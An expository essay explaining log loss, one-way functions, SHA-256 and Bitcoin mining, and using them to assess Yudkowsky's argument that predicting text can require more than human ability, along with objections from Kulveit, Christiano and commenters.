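# One-way functions, hashes and text that no learner can predict

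## Predicting text, and functions that are hard to reverse

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web. Most of this writing is ordinary prose, but some of it contains strings produced by calculations that are quick to run but that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time. Examples include a long number next to its two prime factors, and a password next to its scrambled "fingerprint". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used such strings in 2023 to argue that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Judging that argument requires knowing how predictions are scored in training and what cryptographers mean by a function that is hard to reverse.

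### Next-token prediction and log loss

Language models split text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Bunescu's university lecture slides, *Language Modeling Architectures*, use the fragment "AI systems use machine" and offer "eat", "learning" and "frogs" as possible next words. A good model gives most of the probability to "learning" and very little to each of the others. Any system that does this is a *predictor*, whether or not it is a neural network.

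A *generator* only has to produce text. Someone typing a message is a generator, and doesn't need to know how probable the message was. A program can turn a predictor into a generator by repeatedly drawing a token at random according to the predictor's probabilities and appending it to the text. Chatbots write in roughly this way.

Training scores a predictor by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

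loss = −log₂ p = log₂(1/p)

Suppose the text reports a fair coin flip and the predictor gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. The loss is log₂ 2 = 1 bit either way. If the next token is instead a random hexadecimal character, one of the sixteen symbols 0–9 and a–f, a predictor that spreads its probability evenly gives each symbol 1/16 and has a loss of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The loss is about 0.15 bits if the predictor gave the right token a probability of 0.9, about 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01, and zero if it gave 1. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the older name for this quantity, *surprisal*.

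Overconfidence increases a predictor's average loss on random text. A predictor that assigns probability 0.9 to heads for a fair coin loses 0.15 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, an average of 1.74 bits. It would lose only 1 bit by assigning 0.5 to each side. Losses add up along a text, so any predictor loses at least 256 bits on average over 64 random hexadecimal characters.

*Computational Entropy*, Vadhan's survey of the links between randomness and computing power, defines the entropy of a random source as the average of log₂(1/p) under the source's own probabilities. No predictor can have a lower average loss than the entropy. The definition ignores computing time, so if the context leaves only one possible continuation, that continuation has zero entropy even if working it out would take longer than the age of the universe.

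A model's predictions depend on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. After each batch of predictions, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then uses *gradient descent* to move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over the rest of the text.

Log loss doesn't account for whether a character could have been predicted with more computation. A loss of four bits counts the same whether the character was truly random or could have been worked out by an enormous calculation.

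### What makes a function one-way

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert, even on average. Vadhan credits the idea to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, in 1976. Let f be a function that turns any string of n bits into another string of n bits. It is one-way if it meets two conditions:

1. Some program computes f(x) in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n.
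2. Take any constant c and any algorithm A that runs in at most n^c steps. Pick x at random, and give A only the output f(x). For all sufficiently large n, the probability that A returns a string which f maps to that same output is at most 1/n^c.

A string that f maps to a given output is a *preimage* of that output. So the second condition limits how often any efficient algorithm can find a preimage.

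Since the bound has to hold for every c, the success probability must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n¹⁰ and every other such fraction. Cryptographers call such a probability *negligible*. The function 2^−n is an example. At n = 10 it is about one in a thousand, far larger than 1/n¹⁰, which is one in ten billion. From n = 59 onwards it is smaller than 1/n¹⁰, and at n = 100 it is smaller by a factor of about ten billion. The standard is this demanding because an attacker who repeats a negligible-chance attempt a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance of success.

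In this definition the input is random, so a function does not qualify merely because a few of its outputs are hard to invert. Any preimage counts as a success, even if it differs from the original x, so functions that only discard information do not qualify either. A function that outputs all zeros for every input hides x completely, but it is trivial to invert because every string is a preimage.

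Vadhan's definition also allows the attacker A to be a different program for each input length. It limits only the program's size and running time, not how the program was produced, so A can be a trained neural network. If f is one-way in this sense, then no networks whose size and running time grow polynomially with n can invert it on more than a negligible share of long random inputs, regardless of how long they were trained or on what data.

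### Two candidates: multiplying primes and SHA-256

Multiplication is the most familiar candidate. Anyone can work out 1931 × 3571 = 6,895,601 on paper. Recovering the factors from 6,895,601 takes longer. Someone who tries the primes in order, starting from 2, finds the factor 1931 on the 294th attempt. With primes of 300 digits each, the schoolbook method of multiplication needs about 90,000 single-digit products, which is trivial for a computer, while trial division would have some 10²⁹⁷ primes to go through. There are much better factoring methods than trial division, but no published method is fast enough on ordinary computers for numbers of this size. The inputs have to be large primes, because the product of two random whole numbers is even three times out of four, and then 2 is a factor.

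The other candidate is a *cryptographic hash*, a public function that turns any text into a short string of fixed length and that its designers intend to be infeasible to invert. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies several, among them SHA-256. (NIST is the US standards agency.) SHA-256 pads the message, cuts it into blocks of 512 bits, and mixes each block into a running state of eight 32-bit words by rotating bits, combining them with logical operations and adding. The final state is the hash. It has 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3*, a page for programmers who want to check their code, lists the SHA-256 hash of the three-letter text "abc":

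```
ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223
b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad
```

The function contains no secret, so anyone who runs it on "abc" gets this string. Any change to the message will almost certainly give a different string. NIST says it is "computationally infeasible" to find a message that corresponds to a given hash.

That wording is necessarily looser than the formal definition, which describes what happens as n grows without limit. SHA-256 has one fixed output length, so a fixed, though enormous, amount of work is always enough to find a preimage. For a single function like this, "infeasible" means beyond any realistic amount of computing.

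A hash is hard to invert when its input came from a very large set of roughly equally likely possibilities, but not when the input is easy to guess. The hash of "abc" does not protect "abc", because there are only 17,576 strings of three lower-case letters and a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second. Hashing does not protect a common password or a well-known sentence either.

### Fixed, checkable, and feasible to find

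Suppose each line of a web page consists of a SHA-256 hash followed by its input, a string of 32 random hexadecimal characters. A predictor can see this pattern from the earlier lines. It has just read the hash on a new line and must now predict the next 32 characters.

The context almost certainly determines those characters. There are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so the chance that a different 32-character string has the same hash is around one in 2¹²⁸. Anyone can check a proposed string by hashing it and comparing the result, but no published method can feasibly find the string. A machine that tried 10²¹ strings a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all.

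People often slide from one of these properties to another, usually from "the text determines the answer" to "a good enough predictor would learn the answer". They come apart in most combinations:

| What comes next | Does the context fix it? | Can one check a proposal quickly? | Is it feasible to find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of a fair coin flip | No | No | No |
| An example, after "An example of an even number is" | No | Yes | Yes, but not which one the writer chose |
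| A hash, after its input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The 32-character random input, after its hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| The first character of that input, alone | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, the whole input can be checked but its first character can't be checked on its own, because a quick way to check each character in turn would make the hash easy to invert. Sixteen tries at each of 32 positions, 512 in all, would give the entire input. Language models predict token by token, so being able to check a finished answer gives them little direct help with its opening.

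A one-way function may still reveal individual characters of its input, because the definition requires only that finding a whole preimage be hard. A function could copy half of its input straight into its output, scramble the other half, and still be one-way. No publicly known method guesses even one character of a random SHA-256 input better than chance, but this reflects what people have tried on SHA-256 and does not follow from one-wayness.

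The line also gets easier to predict as it goes on. Once the predictor has seen 31 of the 32 characters, it could find the last one by hashing sixteen candidates. With five characters left, about a million hashes would be enough. The change is sharper in the prime example, where a single division gives the rest after "6895601 = 1931 ×". The hard part of such a text is its beginning, and how far that part extends depends on how much computing the predictor can do per token.

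A predictor with unlimited computing power would have a loss of essentially zero bits on the 32 characters, while one that can do no better than chance would lose 4 bits on each, or 128 bits in total, even though both have the same text and the same rule. Finzi and colleagues argue more generally that the same data can be random for one observer and structured for another, depending on their computing resources.

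### A conjecture that implies P ≠ NP

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle the most famous open question in computer science, P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the question with Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. They report that most computer scientists believe P and NP are different. The question was still open at the end of November 2026.

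When a function f is quick to compute, a proposed preimage can be checked quickly by running f on it. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could therefore find preimages for any such f, and no function would be one-way. So if any one-way function exists, P does not equal NP.

The existence of one-way functions implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP would mean that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly have hard cases, but not that randomly chosen cases are hard, which a one-way function requires. A one-way function also requires that hard cases be easy to generate together with their solutions, since whoever computes f(x) starts from x. Nothing proved so far rules out a world in which hard puzzles exist but nobody can make one up together with its answer.

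It is even less certain that any particular candidate is one-way, since SHA-256 could turn out to be easy to reverse, or numbers easy to factor, even if other one-way functions exist. The question is still under discussion. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged a faster move away from some older cryptography, although Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that the agency did not flag RSA, the encryption system that relies on factoring.

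We assume for now that the hash is infeasible to invert. Whoever made the page of hashes chose each input, ran a fast public function on it, and printed the hash before the input. To a predictor reading from left to right, each input looks like the result of a search for something that produces the hash, though nobody did that search and nobody could. What would the predictor have to be able to do to predict this text well, and what does it learn from training on it?

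## Why knowing an optimizer's goal can leave its answer unpredictable

To predict the inputs on the page of hashes, a predictor has to find each input from its hash. Given a hash function H and a hash y, its goal is to find an x such that H(x) = y. An *optimizer* is a process that searches possible answers for one that does well by some standard. Here the standard is whether H(x) = y, which each x either passes or fails. This standard is public, but people can know it without knowing which x comes next on the page.

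Knowing an optimizer's goal usually helps predict its answer. If a driver wants the quickest road from one town to another, an observer with a map can often work out the route, because redoing the driver's search, or enough of it, takes little computation. With a hash, redoing the search takes a very large amount of computation, which can be calculated.

### The cost of repeating the search

Cryptographers do this calculation for an idealized hash called a *random oracle*. It works like a sealed machine that flips 256 fair coins for each new input, reports the result, and repeats that result whenever the input comes up again. Anyone may use the machine, but using it is the only way to learn about the hash.

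Suppose x is one of N = 2^k equally likely strings. A predictor gets y = H(x) and may make q trials. The first trial hits x with probability 1/N. If it misses, the machine returns 256 coin flips that have nothing to do with x, so the predictor has ruled out one string and the other N − 1 are still equally likely. The same happens after every miss. Choosing later trials in the light of earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers contain no clue to x. The q trials therefore include x with probability q/N. If they all miss, the predictor can still name one of the remaining strings blindly:

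P(success) = q/N + (1 − q/N) × 1/(N − q) = (q + 1)/2^k

This ignores the chance that some other string also has the hash y, which is about q in 2²⁵⁶.

For the 32-character inputs, k is 128. A predictor that made 2⁸⁰ trials would have about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of finding x. Trying candidates one by one takes 2¹²⁷ trials on average, half the total, as Bellare and Rogaway derive for someone trying every key of a cipher. Searching barely helps to predict even the first character, because after any realistic number of misses, the remaining strings are still spread almost evenly over the sixteen possible first characters. Such a character is an *infeasible target*, a token that the preceding text determines but that no predictor with realistic computing power can guess better than chance.

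A quantum computer would need only about √N steps, here 2⁶⁴. *Tight Quantum Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that a quantum computer cannot do substantially better.

A trained model has one advantage over the predictor in this calculation, since its weights might already store facts about H. A table listing every input with its hash would reduce the search to a lookup. Dodis, Guo and Katz, in *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete*, describe a smaller table, due to Martin Hellman, for which storage and search time are each about N^(2/3). With N = 2¹²⁸ that is still 2⁸⁵, and building the table takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations. They also prove that any scheme with S bits of stored information and T trials succeeds with probability at most about ST/N + T/N, leaving out constants and logarithms. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores roughly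 2⁴⁴ bits. If it could also make 2⁴⁰ trials for each answer, the limit would be about one in 18 trillion.

No real hash function is a random oracle. SHA-256 is a short published program, so an attacker can study its internal steps rather than just query it. As Block (2026) points out in *Lecture 5*, proofs about random oracles cover only attacks that don't use the particular hash's properties. For SHA-256, then, the formula describes only the best publicly known attack.

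### Bitcoin mining, and a header with one number missing

Nobody will ever finish the search for a random 128-bit input. Bitcoin mining is a similar search with a goal loose enough to reach.

Bitcoin is a digital currency that keeps its transactions in a public chain of blocks. Blockstream's *Block Header* lists the six fields in each block's 80-byte header: a version number, the hash of the previous block, a hash that commits to all the transactions in the block (the *Merkle root*), a timestamp, the current target in coded form, and a 32-bit number called the *nonce*. To add a block, a miner must find a header that, when hashed twice with SHA-256, gives a number no larger than the target T. Each trial succeeds with probability T/2²⁵⁶, so the search takes 2²⁵⁶/T trials on average, while checking a solution takes one, as the *Bitcoin Developer Reference* explains.

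Bitcoin's software resets the target every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes. Miners usually quote the *difficulty*, a number which, multiplied by 2³², gives the expected number of trials. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, with the next reset due around 11 December. A block therefore takes

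145.09 × 10¹² × 2³² ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ ≈ 2⁷⁹ trials

on average. That matches a network making about 1.04 × 10²¹ trials a second for ten minutes. All the Bitcoin miners in the world together are thus about as fast as the imaginary machine that would need 11 billion years to try every 32-character input.

There are only 2³² possible nonces, about 4.3 billion. If a miner fixes the other five fields, the chance that any nonce works is about one in 145 trillion. Miners therefore keep changing something else in the header, such as the timestamp or the choice of transactions, and go through the nonces again. *Block Chain*, a guide on Bitcoin's developer site, notes that several header fields are easy to modify.

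Suppose a web page prints a solved header with only the nonce hidden. A predictor can recover the nonce in at most 2³² trials, which would take about seven minutes on a laptop making ten million trials a second. Finding a new block at that speed would take two billion years on average. The predictor is looking for the same number that the miner found and uses the same check, but the printed fields already contain most of the miner's work, because only about one version of them in 145 trillion has a working nonce.

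If the page also hid the timestamp, and the reader knew it to within two hours, there would be 7,200 times as many candidates. A long search could still cover them. If the page hid the Merkle root as well, and gave no list of transactions to compute it from, the task would be hopeless. Even a predictor that could run 2⁷⁹ trials would almost certainly find a different valid header from the one on the page. An answer can therefore be much easier or much harder to predict than it was to find, depending on what the context leaves out.

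### Inputs that people are likely to choose

The formula (q + 1)/2^k applies when every input is equally likely, which isn't true of passwords. A predictor can try passwords in order of popularity. After q trials, its chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of the q most popular passwords.

The relevant measure is *min-entropy*, which Vadhan defines as the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely value. If a password has k bits of min-entropy, no single guess is right with probability above 2^−k, so q guesses succeed with probability at most q/2^k.

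Ordinary entropy can greatly overstate how hard a password is to guess. Suppose half the users of a website choose evenly among 1,000 favourite passwords and the other half use random 128-bit strings. The entropy is about 70 bits, but an attacker can find the passwords of half the users with at most 1,000 guesses each. The min-entropy is only about 11 bits.

When people choose the inputs, learning helps a great deal, because a model trained on a large amount of human writing has learned which names, phrases and dates people like to use. This can make the list of candidates much shorter. The model hasn't learned to reverse the hash, so it still has to hash the candidates, unless it has memorized the hash and its password from its training data. Many websites add a *salt*, a random public string, to each password before hashing it, so that a stored table of hashes made for one salt is no use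 for another. Salting doesn't protect a common password from someone who tries popular passwords with the right salt.

### One-way functions that reveal most of their input

Even when the input is random, a one-way function may hide very little of it. One can write the function mentioned earlier, which copies half of its input into its output, as

f(a, b) = (g(a), b)

where g is one-way and a and b are random strings of equal length. Ghosh (2016), in *Scribe for Lecture 12*, gives the same example with the halves swapped. To see why f is hard to invert, suppose that some algorithm could do it. Given g(a), one could make up a random b, place it after g(a), run the algorithm, and keep the first half of its answer. That would invert g, which is supposed to be infeasible.

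The hidden part of the input can be far smaller than half. Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, note that a one-way function may scramble only a few of its input bits and output the rest unchanged. If some functions take exponential time to invert, scrambling about (log₂ n)² of the n bits is enough to keep the function one-way. For an input of a million bits, that is about 400, and the function could output the other 999,600 unchanged.

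The hidden bits needn't be in fixed positions, either. Suppose f takes a second random input, a list of positions in x. It outputs the list, the bits of x at those positions, and the result of applying g to the other bits. If each position has a 90% chance of being on the list, anyone can guess any given bit of x with 95% accuracy, because the output shows the bit 90% of the time and a coin flip is right half the time when it doesn't. Recovering all of x is still infeasible.

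### The Goldreich–Levin theorem

If every yes-or-no fact about x were easy to compute from f(x), one could recover x bit by bit, and f would not be one-way. Cryptographers therefore look for a *hard-core bit*, a yes-or-no fact about x that is easy to compute from x but that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. No single fact works for every one-way function because, as Ghosh explains, for any fact there is a one-way function that includes it in its output.

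Goldreich and Levin's solution was to choose the fact at random. Let f be any one-way function, and let x and r be independent random strings of n bits. Their theorem says that no polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) and r can guess

⟨x, r⟩ = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + … + xₙrₙ (mod 2)

with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. The 1s in r select some of the positions in x, and the hard-core bit is the *parity* of x at those positions, meaning whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. With x = 1011 and r = 0110, the selected bits are 0 and 1, so the parity is 1. It is easy to see why this works for the leaky functions above. A random selection almost certainly includes some of the hidden bits, and a single unknown bit is enough to make the parity unknown.

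The proof shows that anyone who could predict these parities even slightly better than chance could use the predictions to recover x. *Lecture 5* (Kalai, 2025) builds up the argument from easier cases.

If the predictor is always right, asking it for the parity with r = 1000…0 gives the first bit of x. Asking with r = 0100…0 gives the second bit, and so on, so n questions recover all of x.

A predictor that is right for slightly more than three quarters of all r might be wrong about exactly those n strings, so we have to query it less directly. To find bit i, we pick a random r and request two parities, one for r and one for r with its i-th bit flipped. The two selections differ only at position i, so the parities differ exactly when xᵢ is 1. In the example, flipping the last bit of r gives 0111 and changes the parity from 1 to 0, so the last bit of x is 1. Each answer is wrong less than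 a quarter of the time, so both are right more than half the time. A majority vote over many random r then gives the bit.

This no longer works with a predictor that is right only 51% of the time, because at least one of the two answers could be wrong in up to 98% of cases. Goldreich and Levin instead use the predictor for only one parity of each pair and guess the other. The vote needs too many pairs for them to guess every parity separately, but they can compute most of the parities from a few guesses. Adding the parities for two strings r and s gives the parity for their bitwise sum, so correct guesses for 21 random strings give correct parities for all the sums of those strings, about two million of them.

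Suppose x has n = 128 bits and the predictor is right with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is 0.01. Then n/ε² = 1.28 million votes on each position recover every bit of x at least three quarters of the time. The sums aren't fully independent, but any two of them are, and the standard bound on the vote's error requires only that. There are about two million ways to fill in the 21 guesses, so one can try them all, get a candidate x from each, and apply f to see which candidate is right. The method queries the predictor about 270 million times and also needs a lot of arithmetic, but this is tiny next to the 2¹²⁷ trials of a blind search.

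Suppose a text prints f(x), then r, then the parity. If f never sends two inputs to the same output, f(x) and r determine the last bit, but an efficient predictor can do no better than give each value a probability of about 1/2, for a loss of about one bit. The theorem depends on the text including the random string r. It is not known whether every one-way function has a hard-core bit without such an addition (Garg, *One-Way Functions*, 2026). The theorem also doesn't show that the first character of a SHA-256 input is unpredictable.

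### What a predictor can still get right

Many features of an unpredictable answer are easy to predict. On the page of hashes, a 32-character hexadecimal string follows every hash. If another column gave the result of the check, every entry would be "valid".

A list of recent Bitcoin block hashes has even more structure. At the current difficulty, every valid hash, as usually written, starts with nineteen zeros followed by a 0 or a 1. The other 44 characters look random. A predictor that knows the target can therefore reduce its loss on each hash by about 79 of the 256 bits, and the miners needed about 2^79 trials to find each hash. Knowing the goal helps the predictor only with the part of the hash that the miners were searching for.

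We can also predict whether a search will succeed if we know how much computing power the searcher has. The world's miners will almost certainly find a block today, while a single laptop has almost no chance. The exact moment is a matter of luck. On 26 November 2026 the network went 98 minutes without a block, the longest gap since July, according to the Taiwanese news report *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (品傳媒, 2026). With blocks arriving every ten minutes on average, chance alone would produce a gap that long about once every four months.

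Being sure that an answer will pass a check normally changes the probabilities we give to the possible answers. Someone who learns that a die landed on an even number can rule out 1, 3 and 5 and give 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each. A realistic predictor can be just as sure that the next string on the page of hashes will pass the check. But it has no way to find out which string that is, so it has to spread its probability over all 2¹²⁸ strings, even though nearly all of them would fail.

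## The argument that text can ask more of its predictor than of its writer

A few lines of code can write a page of hashes and inputs, but nobody can predict such a page. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) uses this contrast to attack the common belief that language models trained on human writing can't become more able than the humans who wrote it. The "GPTs" of the title are OpenAI's series of language models, and GPT-4 had come out a month before the paper.

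### The belief in a human ceiling

BabyBeluga, a commenter under the post, had heard skilled Google engineers say that even enormous networks would stop at human-level intelligence, because the internet itself is at that level. The argument is still common, according to *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter from summer 2026 whose author admits to having been confused about it for a long time.

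Yudkowsky argues that training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the particular token that a person wrote next, not for resembling that person. He is answering the argument that a model that learns by imitating people has nothing left to learn once its imitation is perfect, because it is then exactly as able as the person it imitates.

### From prime factors to a claim about training

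The argument has four steps:

1. The log loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
2. Some tokens are easy for a writer to produce but hard to predict from the text before them.
3. On such text, a model that is only as able as the writer has a higher loss than a more able model could have.
4. So a model that has reached human ability can still lower its loss by becoming more able.

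Step 1 is just the definition of log loss. Step 2 needs examples, and Yudkowsky's first is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer only has to multiply the primes and put the product first, while the predictor has to factor the product. The difficulty comes entirely from this order, because a predictor given the primes first would only have to multiply them.

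Now suppose that the primes have 300 digits each, and that the person who wrote one line must predict a line by somebody else. This person can write such lines but will still fail to predict one. Yudkowsky says that GPT "obviously isn't going to" predict them successfully either for primes of any significant size. The example describes what a lower loss would require and isn't a forecast that GPT will achieve it.

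His other mathematical example is a hash followed by its input, which he uses to compare prediction with training a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. In a GAN, one network, the generator, produces samples, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. To produce a convincing line for the page of hashes, a generator can pick 32 random characters, hash them, and put the hash in front. Even a discriminator that can compute hashes couldn't distinguish this line from a real one, because real lines were made the same way. A predictor with the same abilities would lose about 128 bits on the input. Cryptographers can prove that gaps like this exist, given standard assumptions.

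The comparison works only because the generator also chooses the hash. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher previously at OpenAI, pointed out in a comment on the post that a GAN which has to continue a given text faces an even harder task than a predictor. A generator given a hash has to find a real preimage, since the discriminator would reject anything else. A predictor can at least spread its probability evenly and limit its loss to four bits a character. So generating text isn't always easier than predicting it, but it is easier when the generator can choose the preimage first and then compute its hash.

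Yudkowsky's other examples are less mathematical. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened that day, which may have surprised everyone. The writers only had to observe what a predictor would have to anticipate. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting which ones takes knowledge of their habits. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to reproduce their errors on stage without necessarily being prone to them herself.

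The most extreme example is a person who makes up nonsense words, the last of them "mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read everything this person ever posted and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss would be log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A predictor that gave every five-letter string equal probability would have a loss of 23.5 bits. One that favored letter combinations that sound like words would do somewhat better, but still far worse than the imagined mind.

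A coin flip is also easier to simulate than to predict, as one commenter noted under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, because a simulated coin only has to land heads half the time. But a predictor that gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each already has the lowest average loss it can get from the text alone, so the coin supports step 2 but not step 3. Step 3 needs a context that gives information about the token. The hash example meets this condition, since the context fixes the input almost with certainty. It is less clear how much a lifetime of social media posts reveals about "mongo".

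Yudkowsky concludes that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a task harder than being an actual human. He adds that since the task is different and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs came to think the way humans do. Most of the criticism was about these two claims.

### Kulveit's objections

Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, agreed that predicting the internet has no human ceiling, but thought that parts of the reasoning were wrong.

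Kulveit's first objection is that human brains face a task of the same kind. Part of a brain's work is to predict what the senses will deliver next and correct itself when it is wrong. Scott Alexander makes this comparison at length in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* and calls it very close though not exact. The brain's task has no upper limit on difficulty either. Kulveit mentions a friend who worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the combined results of a huge number of particle collisions. Someone who reads the page of hashes from left to right also sees the same unpredictable characters, and nobody would expect this to make the reader superhuman.

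Kulveit also objects that one can't rank tasks by difficulty without saying how well they have to be done. Predicting the signals from a human retina and predicting the next word on the internet are equally hard if the standard is perfection. Predicting the retina well enough to get through the day is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but this tells us little because the standards are so different. With more realistic standards, there is no clear ranking, since people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail to do the human task as well as people do. Kulveit can't store a random number of 50,000 digits, as his phone can, but failing at something another system can do doesn't make a system less intelligent overall.

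There is evidence that people are worse than language models at next-token prediction. An older comparison had suggested the opposite, with a perplexity of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. (Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits, so these figures correspond to about 3.6 and 4.4 bits per word.) *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* points out that the two figures came from different collections of text. But the models' advantage is narrow. Another commenter, Ward A, gave the example of a sentence about a rainy day in "Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether a model knows the country, but the loss counts the word "capital" just as much, and a model can beat people on average by predicting many such words better.

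The objection most relevant to hashes is that brains and models have limited computation, so they don't try to predict everything and do best by using it where it reduces error most. Kulveit argues that a capable but limited mind would therefore not put much effort into predicting a list that the context describes as random numbers, especially if reversing the process behind them seemed to require a lot of computation. Similarly, he says that modeling a person's systematic mistakes can be worthwhile, but predicting the random ones is like predicting lottery numbers. He concludes that some predictions do require superhuman powers, but that this "does not inform us about what GPT-x will learn".

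Somebody in the thread tested this by offering a million dollars for a proof, within five minutes, that P ≠ NP. The task is very hard and the reward is high, but the offer makes nobody smarter. The other person replied that they had at least predicted their own sensory input well during those five minutes, since they were sitting in a quiet room. They saw a real difference between the concrete tasks that GPTs and people face today, whatever the two have in common in the limit.

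### Which claim Yudkowsky was answering

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He said Kulveit had taken him to be making the broader claim that GPT's task is harder than every task one could attribute to a human brain, which he agreed would be false. He had been answering people who think a model has no use for abilities beyond those of the humans it imitates.

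Kulveit accepted that those people are wrong but still thought that the post's reasoning didn't support its conclusions. The dispute came up again in later reviews of the post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One reader accused Yudkowsky of arguing for a modest claim, that the training task is a prediction task, and then asserting a bold one about what GPTs are. Another defended him by saying that "harder than being an actual human" means only that the task leaves room for improvement beyond human ability, which is also true of chess or of calculating the digits of pi. A reply in the thread affirms this as "my intended reading".

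Read this way, the claim survives Kulveit's objection about standards because it has a specific standard, the lowest possible loss, which human ability isn't enough to reach. The sentence about how GPTs think doesn't follow as easily. As the critical reviewer noted, two systems may think differently because their tasks are different, whichever task is harder. Kulveit thought that limits on computation and differences in design could push a model either towards human ways of thinking or away from them.

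### Encrypted rock paper scissors

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on more points than Kulveit did. He thought it best to see GPT as a predictor, and expected it to think very differently from people and to become much smarter than them in the limit. (He also raised the separate question of whether models get their most useful reasoning by copying the steps people write down.) But he didn't find it very meaningful to talk about how difficult a task is when a model can keep improving at it almost indefinitely and is nowhere near the limit. He thought reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task.

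When someone asked why difficulty should be meaningless below the limit, Christiano described a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. But a program can win a third of its games by playing at random, and the difficulty of perfect play doesn't make that result any more impressive.

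The analogy works only if the encryption mixes fresh random data into each message, as RSA does in practice. Otherwise a player could encrypt "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with the public key and see which result matched the ciphertext.

Suppose the opponent picks moves at random. A player who ignores the encrypted message wins a third of the games, and a predictor of the opponent's moves incurs a loss of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits on each move. Winning even 40% of the games in the long run would require extracting information from the encrypted message. So winning a third of the games is trivial, but winning even slightly more is infeasible. Chess, by contrast, has many levels of skill between a beginner and the best program, and a player who improves a little wins a little more often.

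BabyBeluga had already answered the charge that such examples are uninformative. Christiano might find it obvious that a perfect loss requires more than human ability, but many capable people don't. The Google engineers dropped their objection when they heard the hash example. They were right to, because they had said that human data *must* impose a human limit, and a single counterexample refutes that claim, even if no model will ever solve it. But it doesn't show how far beyond human ability a real model will get.

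### Three claims to keep apart

The hash example can seem to support three different claims:

- **No human ceiling:** a predictor can in principle have a lower loss than human ability allows.
- **Superhuman training:** training on human text actually pushes models past human ability.
- **An inner optimizer:** a model trained in this way comes to contain a search that compares possible answers against a goal.

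The example proves that there is no human ceiling, since a predictor with unlimited computing power would have almost no loss on the page of hashes. But the proof relies on a predictor that nobody can build. A laptop that tries a million candidates can find only the last five characters of an input, which reduces the loss from 128 bits to about 108. This makes it better than any unaided person at predicting such lines, but it doesn't make it more intelligent than other laptops.

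The example doesn't support the claim about superhuman training, and it shows that the claim doesn't follow from the absence of a ceiling. If training produced every ability that would lower the loss, models would learn to invert SHA-256. Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect them to factor large numbers. Whether training produces an ability therefore depends on whether a model can represent it and whether gradient descent can find it.

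Two commenters disagreed about how this applies to chess. One, titotal, imagined a future GPT that had seen only games between humans. It would learn to predict the moves of a champion like Magnus Carlsen, but would lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often mention an outcome before the events that led to it. If the winner's name came before the moves, one could ask for a game that White wins and perhaps get superhuman play. If a text gave the outputs of logical circuits before their inputs, a good enough predictor could solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Shlomi didn't expect this from "GPT-9" either, but blamed the limits of training and model design, not the loss function. But titotal still considered the loss function a poor way to get strong play from a given amount of computation. Shlomi was defending the claim that there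 is no ceiling, while titotal mostly doubted that training would get past human ability.

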